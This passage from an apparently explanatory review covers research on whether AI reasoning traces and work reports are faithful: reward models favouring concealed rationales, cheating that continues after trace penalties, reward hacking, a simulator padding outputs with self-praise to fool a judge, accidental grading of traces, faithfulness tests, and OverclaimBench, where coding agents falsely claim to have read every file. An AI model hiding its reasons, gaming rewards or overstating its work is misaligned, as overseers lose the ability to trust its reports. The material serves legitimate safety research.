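In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested this incentive in two settings. In Math Book, Llama 3.1 8B had to solve a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt included a worked solution to the problem and an instruction not to use it. In BiasQA, the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned an occupation, such as toolmaker. The prompt instructed it not to rely on gender stereotypes about jobs.

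The experiment tested whether the model used the forbidden information by replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". Before any further training, the model already used the solutions more than it acknowledged. When it always picked its most likely next token, having the solution raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but raised the rate at which it acknowledged using the solutions by only 1.6 points.

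Ferreira and colleagues then looked at how a publicly available reward model scored the responses. Correct answers scored higher than wrong ones, and they scored highest when the rationale didn't mention using the solution.

Just using this reward model to pick the best of 16 responses in BiasQA raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, while the share that acknowledged the occupation's influence rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. The Math Book result is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and acknowledgement fell from 2.7% to 1.7%, but the advantage of having the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. Much of the rise in accuracy may just reflect the reward model's ability to spot correct answers.

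They also used direct preference optimisation to train the language model on pairs of responses that a reward model had ranked highest and lowest. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer, changed that answer when the forbidden information was absent, and didn't acknowledge using that information. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations, based on the majority answer in 16 samples.

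| Setting and reward model | Before training | Ordinary reward | Reward with causal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, 8B reward model | 27.2% | 34.0% | 31.6% |
| Math Book, 27B reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 32.5% |
| BiasQA, 8B reward model | 14.1% | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| BiasQA, 27B reward model | 14.1% | 25.0% | 11.7% |

Ordinary preference training made explanations less faithful in three of these four cases and more faithful in the fourth, BiasQA with the smaller reward model. The effect therefore depends on what the reward model penalises. The increases in Math Book were much smaller, at 0.9 and 2.4 points, when the model always picked its most likely token.

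The last column shows the remedy that Ferreira and colleagues tried. For each response, they had the model answer a copy of the prompt without the forbidden information. If the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when it had that information, they added a confession to the response before the reward model scored it. In Math Book, the confession was "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model could then penalise the use of the solution even if the rationale did not mention it.

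They added the confession whether or not the rationale already contained one, which reduced the advantage of concealment. In the payments example, this would be like lowering the invented rationale's score from 0.8 towards 0.4. A simpler version, which added the confession whenever the two answers differed, didn't require knowing the right answer but was less reliable. Across both versions, the remedy produced fewer unfaithful explanations than ordinary preference training in 14 of 16 comparisons.

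The remedy depends on knowing which information to remove. The payments team could test for the influence of the "approved by security" comment only if it already suspected that comments mattered. The experiments also used small models and an instruction chosen to conflict with the easiest way to get a good answer, so they show that the incentive can have an effect, but not how often it does in commercial training.

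### Rewarding only the outcome

Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as passing a set of tests. Korbak and colleagues point out that a reward based purely on outcomes depends on whether the output is correct, regardless of how the model reached it. Such a reward doesn't directly encourage the model to make its trace look good or to make it accurate.

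Traces sometimes become more informative at first. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) cites the finding by Chen, Benton and colleagues that outcome training initially improved chain-of-thought (CoT) faithfulness, which then levelled off. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) followed two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion weights, through 800 training steps. They measured monitorability by multiplying the share of positive cases a monitor caught by the share of negative cases it did not flag, so tossing a coin would score 0.25.

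Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 during the first 300 steps, but the score then fell by 0.04 from its peak. Training on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. The gains didn't consistently follow improvements in ability. Xiong and colleagues linked the gains mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depended more on the trace. A trace can therefore become easier to monitor without influencing the decision more.

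At a much larger scale, Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce the monitorability of OpenAI's models from the GPT-5 generation and earlier. GPT-6 Astra later proved harder to monitor than its predecessor, so this result cannot be assumed to hold for newer models.

Leaving the trace alone has a different drawback when the reward is wrong. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on tasks whose reward contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded only responses that exceeded it. Another asked the model to score two equally good responses fairly but rewarded it for favouring the one from Gemini. A coding task rewarded solutions that passed some tests and failed others. For comparison, they trained copies of the models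 on rewards that matched the instructions.

By the end of training, the models given the faulty rewards did what the reward favoured in 87% of runs on average, versus 5% for the comparison models. A monitor that read only the traces caught 18% of these cases. In the word-limit task, some responses were three times the permitted length even though their traces were mostly about staying within the limit. In the Gemini task, the traces rarely discussed which company's model had written a response, and a stronger monitor didn't help. Some coding traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

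None of these rewards depended on the trace. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that the model mostly reasons about what the prompt asks for while its output adapts to the reward. Removing the word limit from the prompt still left average monitorability low. This kind of unfaithfulness can arise without a grader that favours plausible explanations, because the trace can keep following the prompt after the behaviour has changed.

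### How pressure reaches the trace

Developers can also reward or penalise the trace directly. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied the effect of penalising a model during training for stating an intention to cheat in its trace. The statements disappeared, but the cheating continued. Ferreira and colleagues describe the model as having learned to write traces that misled the monitor. In terms of the reward formula, the penalty lowered the reward for stating the intention, but cheating still earned reward.

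Pressure on the output can have a similar effect. Drori and colleagues argued in *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (2025) that habits a model learns for its outputs can spread to its traces, because the same network writes both. If graders dislike answers that admit relying on a comment, the model may stop mentioning comments in both its answers and its traces.

Grading the output can also affect the trace through the training update. In the method that Yan and Hewitt used, the grader scores only the output, but a high score raises the probability of every token in the run, including those in the trace. Suppose traces that mention the "approved by security" comment usually lead to final reports that mention it too, and graders mark those reports down. Training will then favour traces that omit the comment, even though nobody graded the traces. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues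 (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, also found that traces can become obscure without any training pressure on them.

Commercial developers have sometimes graded traces by mistake. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Anthropic exposed traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude's traces reveal significantly less reasoning than those of OpenAI's models. He doubts that these accidents are the main cause, and thinks it matters more that Claude doesn't strongly distinguish between its trace and its output, so training pressure on one affects the other.

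In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had also seen traces. It found that access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the rewards and that monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. When it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, it found no effect on the model's monitorability score. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern.

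The remaining concern is that the affected grader may have suppressed statements that rarely appear in traces. It scored 1.5% of the runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If one in a thousand of those runs had a trace that mentioned a harmful goal and got a lower score because of it, only about 15 runs in a million would carry the penalty, too few to show up in OpenAI's measurements. In a very large training run, however, the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood's reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that something like this had happened, and considered it very plausible that the spread of pressure from outputs to traces mattered more. Models that learn from the outputs of earlier models might also inherit their uninformative traces.

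### Whether approval tracks accuracy

Rewarding plausibility would do less harm if people found accurate rationales more convincing. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested a related question with 50 participants recruited in university classes. The participants saw GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, each with the same correct answer. The researchers planted one error in some of the traces and asked participants to find it.

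| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located | Willingness to rely on it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| A reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
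| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |

The plan was the most popular format but one of the worst for finding errors. Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors and for critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms.

This is weak evidence that approval and accuracy diverge. The plan beat the step-by-step format by only two votes. People checked reasoning most accurately in the step-by-step format and also rated it highest for reliance and ease of understanding, so a developer who trained on those ratings would have favoured it. The study also measured whether people could find mistakes in the reasoning, not whether the reasoning described how GPT-5 had reached its answer.

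A model graded by another model can learn to raise its score by praising its own output. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates environments, such as a computer terminal, for training agents. During reinforcement learning, a judge model scored how realistic the simulated tool results were. The simulator learned to add assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

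The team based a tenth of the reward on strict automatic checks, told the judge to require exact matches for predictable content, and showed the judge only the predicted result, without the simulator's reasoning. The team didn't report how large the effect had been. The assurances appeared in a simulated tool result, not in a rationale, but an agent could earn credit for an unsupported work report in the same way.

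Yang, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that if an evaluator believes a claim of success, it "rewards the report rather than the work". They also cite an assistant that appended praise of its own answers during training. But in an experiment they mention, a fixed persuasive response with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. An evaluator may therefore reject empty persuasion but still accept a small exaggeration in an otherwise competent report.

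### Testing the explanation in production models

If reward drives the gap, models should leave out a cause more often when admitting it would lower their reward. The evidence is mixed. The low scores for moral dilemmas in Mayne and colleagues' tests fit this prediction, but dilemmas differ from medical records in many other ways.

In Young's cue tests, however, models acknowledged a stolen answer key more often than they acknowledged a professor's opinion, although using a stolen key is surely more embarrassing. This is evidence against the idea that training has taught these models to hide bad behaviour in their traces. It is weaker evidence about preference training, which mostly acts on final answers.

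A better test would compare versions of one production model saved before and after each stage of training. Developers could give every version two kinds of cue, one that graders penalise a model for admitting and one that is harmless to admit, and look only at cases where the cue changed the verdict. If preference training is responsible, models should admit the penalised cue less often after that stage, and the drop should be larger than for the harmless cue. If both rates were equally low after pre-training and stayed there, imitation or limited self-knowledge would be a better explanation.

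Developers could also test directly whether their graders penalize honest rationales. They would write pairs of reports with the same verdict and evidence, one giving the real cause of the verdict and the other a more respectable reason, and score both with the graders they use in training. If the honest reports scored at least as well, the proposed incentive would be absent for that kind of task. If the honest reports scored worse, the developers could train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one with the usual graders and one with graders that ignore the rationale, and check whether only the first copy's rationales became less faithful.

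Outsiders can run parts of this on open models, as Ferreira and colleagues did. For the leading commercial models, only the developers have the graders and earlier versions. Redwood's reviewer asked OpenAI for the average change in reward when a grader can see the trace, divided by the normal spread of rewards during training. This figure would help outsiders judge the pressure on traces.

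## Do the tests measure fidelity?

Researchers need to measure fidelity before and after a stage of training to find out whether it makes rationales less faithful. In all their tests except experiments on activations, they infer the process from what the model writes and how its answers change, so each of these tests depends on an assumption about how a faithful rationale would behave.

### Planting a cue

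In cue tests, a rationale counts as unfaithful if the model switches to the cued answer and the rationale doesn't mention the cue. The result depends partly on how researchers treat answers that would have changed without the cue.

Suppose a team asks an agent 100 multiple-choice questions about code, then asks them again with a cue in each prompt. With the cue, 40 answers change to the cued option, and the trace mentions the cue in 12 of those 40 cases. When the team repeats the questions without a cue, 6 answers change to the same option by chance. The cue therefore probably caused about 34 of the 40 changes, but nobody can tell which ones.

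| Treatment of the 6 chance changes | Mentions ÷ changes | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as caused by the cue | 12 ÷ 40 | 30% |
| Remove them, assuming none mentioned the cue | 12 ÷ 34 | 35% |
| Remove them, assuming they mentioned it as often as the rest | 10.2 ÷ 34 | 30% |
| Remove them, assuming all of them mentioned it | 6 ÷ 34 | 18% |

The last row is an extreme case, but a model can mention a cue without acting on it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that AI judges sometimes mentioned a text's citations even when they called the comparison a tie.

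Chance changes can also be far more common than in this example. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) took problems that small models had got wrong and hinted at the correct answer. When a model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, they asked it again without the hint, and it solved 59% of these problems. If chance explained 59% of the 40 changes in the invented test, only about 16 would be due to the cue, and the true acknowledgement rate could be anywhere from 0% to 75%. Cues that point to a wrong answer, like Young's, are probably less affected, because a model is less likely to give one particular wrong answer by chance.

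Researchers also have to decide what counts as a mention. Young counted only explicit ones, so the classifier may have missed indirect acknowledgements. Zaman and Srivastava used a judge model that agreed with their annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. At those rates, about 4 of the 12 reported mentions in the invented test would be real, and the 40 traces would contain about 14 real mentions. The overall rate would be nearly right, even though most of the traces the judge picked would be wrong.

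Even a cue test with perfect detection checks for only one omitted cause, the one the researchers planted. It can't show whether the stated reasons influenced the judgement.

### Editing the trace

Another approach is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut traces short, paraphrased them, inserted mistakes into them or replaced them with filler dots.

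The model's answer to one question clearly depended on its trace. In the question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead.

Lanham and colleagues found that written reasoning changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. Replacing the reasoning with filler dots didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing it barely affected accuracy, so they found no sign that the model was relying on silent computation or a code hidden in the wording.

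If a model gives the same answer when most of the trace is missing, it may have settled on that answer early. Lanham and colleagues point out that such a trace can still be faithful, and that they had no separate way to observe the model's real reasoning.

Results from this kind of test vary widely. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on the same corruption measure, Gemma 2 9B scored 61 on school mathematics problems and −52 on a logic task. The negative score means corrupting the trace made the model more confident in its answer.

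Angdembay and colleagues compared a similar score with human labels. The score removes each step in turn and measures how far the probability of the answer moves:

S = average over steps i of | P(answer | full trace) − P(answer | trace without step i) |

A trace that people had labelled faithful should outscore one labelled unfaithful, but it did so only 35% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Among correct answers, faithful traces averaged 0.23 and rationalisations 0.41. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model can work out a missing step again if it has really solved the problem, but not if it has written the derivation to fit an answer.

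The human labels are weak evidence too, because annotators couldn't see the process behind the answers. They could probably tell whether an answer was right, and about 69% of the "unfaithful" labels went to wrong answers. Jacovi and Goldberg described this problem, in which human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility rather than its fidelity.

### Why the signal fades as models improve

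Planting errors in a reasoning trace becomes a less informative test as models get better at catching them. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) applied seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models. They made each edit at five points in a trace and had the model continue from each point eight times. The edits included paraphrases, random characters, encyclopedia text, wrong steps and false facts.

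The models recovered from nearly all the edits, and larger models generally recovered more often. One model, given a false rule about multiplying by nine, wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and set up the correct equation. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even with up to five wrong steps spaced through their reasoning. The test used only problems that every model could solve, which probably made recovery easier.

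In the older tests, if an answer stayed the same after a mistake was planted in the trace, this suggested that the model was ignoring its trace. Here, the model corrected the mistake in writing. The effect of paraphrasing is also harder to interpret than it was in 2023, because paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. By Lanham and colleagues' reasoning, this could point to information hidden in the wording. Von Recum and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and the models continued in the more confident style. Doubt was expressed in 15.3% of sentences in ordinary traces and 7.6% after a paraphrase.

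A planted error can still be informative if researchers look at how the model corrects it. *RFEval* (2026) inserts faulty reasoning and looks for "silent corrections", in which the model changes course without acknowledging it. Faithfulness averaged 24% and 28% on the two lowest-scoring kinds of task, both of which have strict logical constraints, and 70% on the highest-scoring kind. The low scores may partly reflect the task, because on strict tasks the model has to correct any error to finish, whereas an argument can often continue from a bad premise.

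Confidence also weakens the signal. Suppose an edit cuts the odds of an answer tenfold. A model that was 70% sure becomes 19% sure, but one that was 99.9% sure is still 99.0% sure. The first change is about 40 times as large when measured by KL divergence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* found such measures less reliable for well-trained, confident models, and mainly used gradients instead, which measure sensitivity to very small changes.

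Harder tasks can restore some of the tests' ability to measure fidelity. Lanham and colleagues found that models relied more on their traces for longer sums. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links a trace's causal role to task difficulty. With one of its edits, called confidence injection, errors carried through to the answer in 36.8% of cases. But researchers would need harder tasks for each new generation of models, and a good score on those tasks would be weak evidence of fidelity on easier ones.

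### Unlearning a reasoning step

Deleting a sentence from a trace leaves the same knowledge in the model's weights, so the model may simply reconstruct it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove it from the weights:

1. The model writes a trace, which the researchers split into sentences.
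2. They train a copy of the model to make one of those sentences less likely.
3. They check that the copy still gives the same answers to 20 unrelated questions and keeps its general knowledge.
4. They ask the copy the original question, without letting it write a trace.

If the answer changes, the sentence probably expressed knowledge that the model was using. The controls worked well. About 95% or more of unrelated answers stayed the same, and scores on a general knowledge exam hardly changed.

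If the answer doesn't change, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have reached the answer another way, or the stated step may have been irrelevant. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound on fidelity. The steps that mattered most in this test also didn't closely match the ones people found plausible.

The method would be hard to use on the payments review because it tests knowledge stored in the weights, and most of the agent's information about the service comes from the files it opens. The model also has to answer without a reasoning trace, so the method can't cover judgements that need one.

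### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava used editing and unlearning to argue that a trace omitting a cue may be incomplete without being false.

The cue test classed at least 80% of the traces from three small models as unfaithful. In another test on those traces, replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. Where unlearning could be used on Llama 3.2 3B, it identified at least one influential step in half or more of the traces.

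They also sampled each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16. It stayed nearly flat as k increased for cues in metadata or cues marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting and the flat curves as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

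Finally, they measured how much of a cue's effect passes through the trace. Let p be the probability of the cued answer, x and x′ the prompts without and with the cue, and c and c′ the traces that the model writes for each:

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect measures how the answer changes when the model gets the trace written under the cue's influence but not the cue itself. With the professor's opinion as the cue, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on every task, even though the traces never mentioned the opinion. The answers therefore depended partly on the traces, which were not just explanations added afterwards.

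A sceptic can accept these results and still call the traces unfaithful. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a faithful explanation names every factor that made a real difference, which clearly includes a cue that reverses the answer. The omission may be even more serious if the cue acts indirectly. If the comment "approved by security" leads the agent to read the validation code more leniently, the written argument will look independent of the comment when it isn't.

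The sampling result is also weaker than it looks. The chance of finding at least one mention can only rise with more samples. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, 16 traces would include a mention 89% of the time, but someone using an agent usually reads only one report. A mention rate near zero would produce the flat curves.

Angdembay and colleagues offer the sceptics limited support. They trained probes to recognise traces in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. In Llama 3.1 8B, those probes were also somewhat better than chance at telling honest mistakes from reasoning that people had labelled unfaithful. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this worked only with hints from a different set of problems. Reasoning that leaves out a hint may therefore have something in common with other unfaithful reasoning, though nobody has identified what.

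Zaman and Srivastava show that a trace that leaves out a cue can still describe steps that contributed to the judgement. But a report that omits the decisive comment misleads someone deciding whether to release the payments service, even if every step it describes played a part.

### AI judges and swapped labels

Researchers can check whether a rationale changes when an irrelevant label does, instead of relying on mentions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple had five small open models judge pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was much better. The judges saw the summaries with no labels, with labels attributing them to a language model or older software, with those labels reversed, or with a credible but uninformative badge. In a fifth condition, they saw the reversed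 labels and then a correction.

With an ordinary prompt, correcting the labels changed 76% to 85% of the verdicts. Explanations also shifted when the verdict stayed the same. About 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations leaned towards the label, compared with 10% or fewer for three of the other judges. When the judges had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone, correcting the labels changed 5% to 22% of verdicts. This lower rate may be partly because the judges called most of the unlabelled pairs ties.

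Some of the results are puzzling. The original labels pulled verdicts entirely towards the favoured summary, but the reversed labels had almost no such effect with the ordinary prompt. If judges were simply following labels, both sets should have worked on equivalent texts. Explanations with the same verdict were reportedly 0.75 to 0.81 apart on a scale where 0.5 means unrelated and 1 means opposite, which is hard to believe for two comments on the same summaries. No confidence intervals are given. A judge could also ignore every label and still invent its reasons, so Tapwal and colleagues are right to describe stability under changed labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

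### Predicting answers to changed questions

Prediction tests, including the one by Mayne and colleagues, measure whether a rationale helps an observer guess the model's answers to related questions. The score depends on the observer and on how researchers change the questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, two AI judges guessed a model's answers to altered questions. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" became a question about a sports car. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15.

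The stronger judge often had less room to improve. On questions with added background facts, it guessed right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge. A low score may therefore mean that the judge already understood the model well.

The choice of questions also determines which causes the test can reveal. If every altered copy of the payments service keeps the "approved by security" comment, a report that omits the comment may still predict the verdicts well. Altered inputs can mislead in other ways. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that models may still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one, and that unnatural text can introduce patterns of its own.

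### Checking the conclusion against the premises

Wang's poker study compares parts of an agent's output with each other, so it doesn't need to identify hidden causes. In the main experiments, three models each played 200 hands, and Wang checked whether their stated decisions matched their actions.

Nearly all of the apparent gap between the agents' written reasoning and their actions came from the method of reading the text. When a program searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", reasoning and action appeared to conflict in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When agents had to put the decision on a labelled line, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often picked the wrong phrase from sentences such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and it found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses.

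Wang then tested whether the agents' decisions followed from their stated reasoning. In a separate run, Haiku had to state its equity (its estimated chance of winning), the pot odds (the equity at which a call breaks even), a rule and a decision. In one hand, it gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. The rule therefore required a raise, since 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

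Of the 653 errors that Wang could interpret, 37.8% came from poor estimates of equity, 28.8% were close calls, and the remaining third contradicted the stated rule. All but one of these 218 contradictions were on the cautious side, whereas an agent that couldn't compare two numbers would have made mistakes in both directions. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced contradictions from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's interpretable errors were contradictions.

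The prompt had dictated the rule, so Haiku may have repeated it without using it. Its remark about several opponents may better describe why it called, and could even be a sensible reason to call. The test reliably detects the contradiction but can't show which part of the rationale is true, and an agent that invents premises to fit its decision would pass.

### Consistency and process

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object that tests of this kind only compare outputs with other outputs. They accept that a faithful explanation must be consistent with the model's answers, but argue that a model could produce a consistent answer and explanation through separate internal processes. When they ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely from one test to another.

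Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, hides random parts of the input to estimate how much each token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. This reveals more than checking the final text, but they still call it a measure of self-consistency rather than fidelity, since similar patterns could come from different computations.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what the agent claims in its rationale. Rerunning the agent without the "approved by security" comment can test a claim about whether the comment affected its judgement, but not a claim about the intermediate steps. For example, when Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it described a method that gives the right answer but isn't the one it used.

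### A reference standard

The tests detect different mismatches, and none of them checks an agent's claims about its actions.

| Test | Omitted cause | Invented cause | Wrong weight | Conclusion contradicts premises | Misreported action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a cue or swapping labels | Yes, but only the planted one | No | No | No | No |
| Editing the trace | No | Weak evidence, since the model may repair the edit | Weak evidence | Sometimes, as a silent correction | No |
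| Unlearning a step | No | Weak evidence, since other routes may exist | Partly | No | No |
| Predicting answers to changed questions | Only if the changes affect it | Only if the changes affect it | Partly | No | No |
| Checking stated premises | No | No | No | Yes | No |

To find out how well a test works, researchers need rationales whose fidelity they already know. Human annotators can't provide this knowledge because they see only the text. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) instead edits a model's knowledge to create two versions that differ on a fact, such as whether something involves Berlin or London. Each version's explanation should be faithful to that version and unfaithful to the other, so when judging either version, a good test should score that version's own explanation higher. Angdembay and colleagues report that prominent tests often failed to beat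 random baselines in a causal evaluation of this general kind.

A standard for agents would also need realistic examples. Angdembay and colleagues found that probes easily detected when a model had justified an answer on command, but probes trained on those cases didn't recognise unfaithful reasoning labelled by people. The faithful and unfaithful rationales should be equally plausible and accompany equally accurate verdicts, or a test could succeed by detecting poor writing or wrong answers. The standard should also cover each kind of mismatch separately, with enough repeated runs to rule out chance.

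For the payments review, researchers could train one copy of the agent to rely on reassuring comments and another to ignore them, then confirm the difference over hundreds of runs. They could pair each copy's verdicts with two equally polished reports, one that cites the comment as a reason and one that doesn't. A valid test would score the report that cites the comment above the other report for the first copy and below it for the second.

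## Do agents' reports match what they did?

A reader can check an agent's claim "I read every file" against the transcript of that one run. This requires neither specially trained copies of the agent nor a theory of how the model reached its verdict.

Other claims in a work report are harder to check. The transcript shows whether an agent ran a test, but it may not show whether the agent's fix works. Researchers differ on which claims they treat as checkable, so their percentages measure different things.

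### Reviews with unopened files

In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, a set of five long but feasible review tasks. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure settings, and a go/no-go check on a payments service. The other two are checking a collection of mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next few weeks from its backlog. Each task has between 100 and 519 files that the agent should read.

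The researchers ran eight proprietary models in the command-line tools that developers normally use with them, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, so there were 1,140 runs in total. Every tool worked, and the files for each task fitted in the context window of every proprietary model. The researchers put no pressure on the agents in the prompts and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review.

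Software measured coverage by counting a file as touched if a tool result contained at least one line found in no other file. If a run missed any file, Claude Opus 4.8 read the final message, the saved report and a list of the touched and untouched files, then put the run in one of three groups. Overclaims falsely claimed a complete review, omissions didn't mention the missed files, and admissions disclosed them. Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions "misleading".

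Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 52.8% were overclaims, 27.5% were omissions and 19.6% were admissions. Overclaims and omissions are both misleading, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, and 54.6% of all runs, produced a misleading report.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Overclaims | Omissions | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
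| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
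| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

(The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews.)

Some agents greatly overstated how much they had read. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single file and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 modules, "not a sample", although it had never opened 46 of them. Agents sometimes reported honestly, too. In another proof review, Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap.

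Omissions are harder to judge because they depend on what the reader assumes. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and Terra had never opened 85 of the modules. Most readers would probably think it had reviewed them all. The prompt had asked about scope, so leaving out the unopened modules was also a poor answer to a direct request.

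The ranking of the models depends on whether omissions count. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, while Claude Fable 5 made one in almost three quarters of its incomplete reviews. But when omissions are included, a manager who assumes that a review covers everything unless told otherwise would be misled about equally often by either model's incomplete reviews.

The coverage measure favours the agents because it counts a file as touched if they saw even one line of it, so a stricter test would find more exaggeration. In one proof review, GPT-5.6 Sol counted as having touched every file but saw only 57% of the lines, and it wrote that it had read all 240 files and checked their steps. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

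However, Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks by trying them on Claude Opus, and found that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% therefore applies to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. The AI judge is a smaller concern. Its answers were consistent, though that does not show they were right. When it judged each incomplete review eight times, it gave the same answer every time in 91.1% of cases, and most of its disagreements were over whether a review was an overclaim or an omission.

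### Missed defects and subagents

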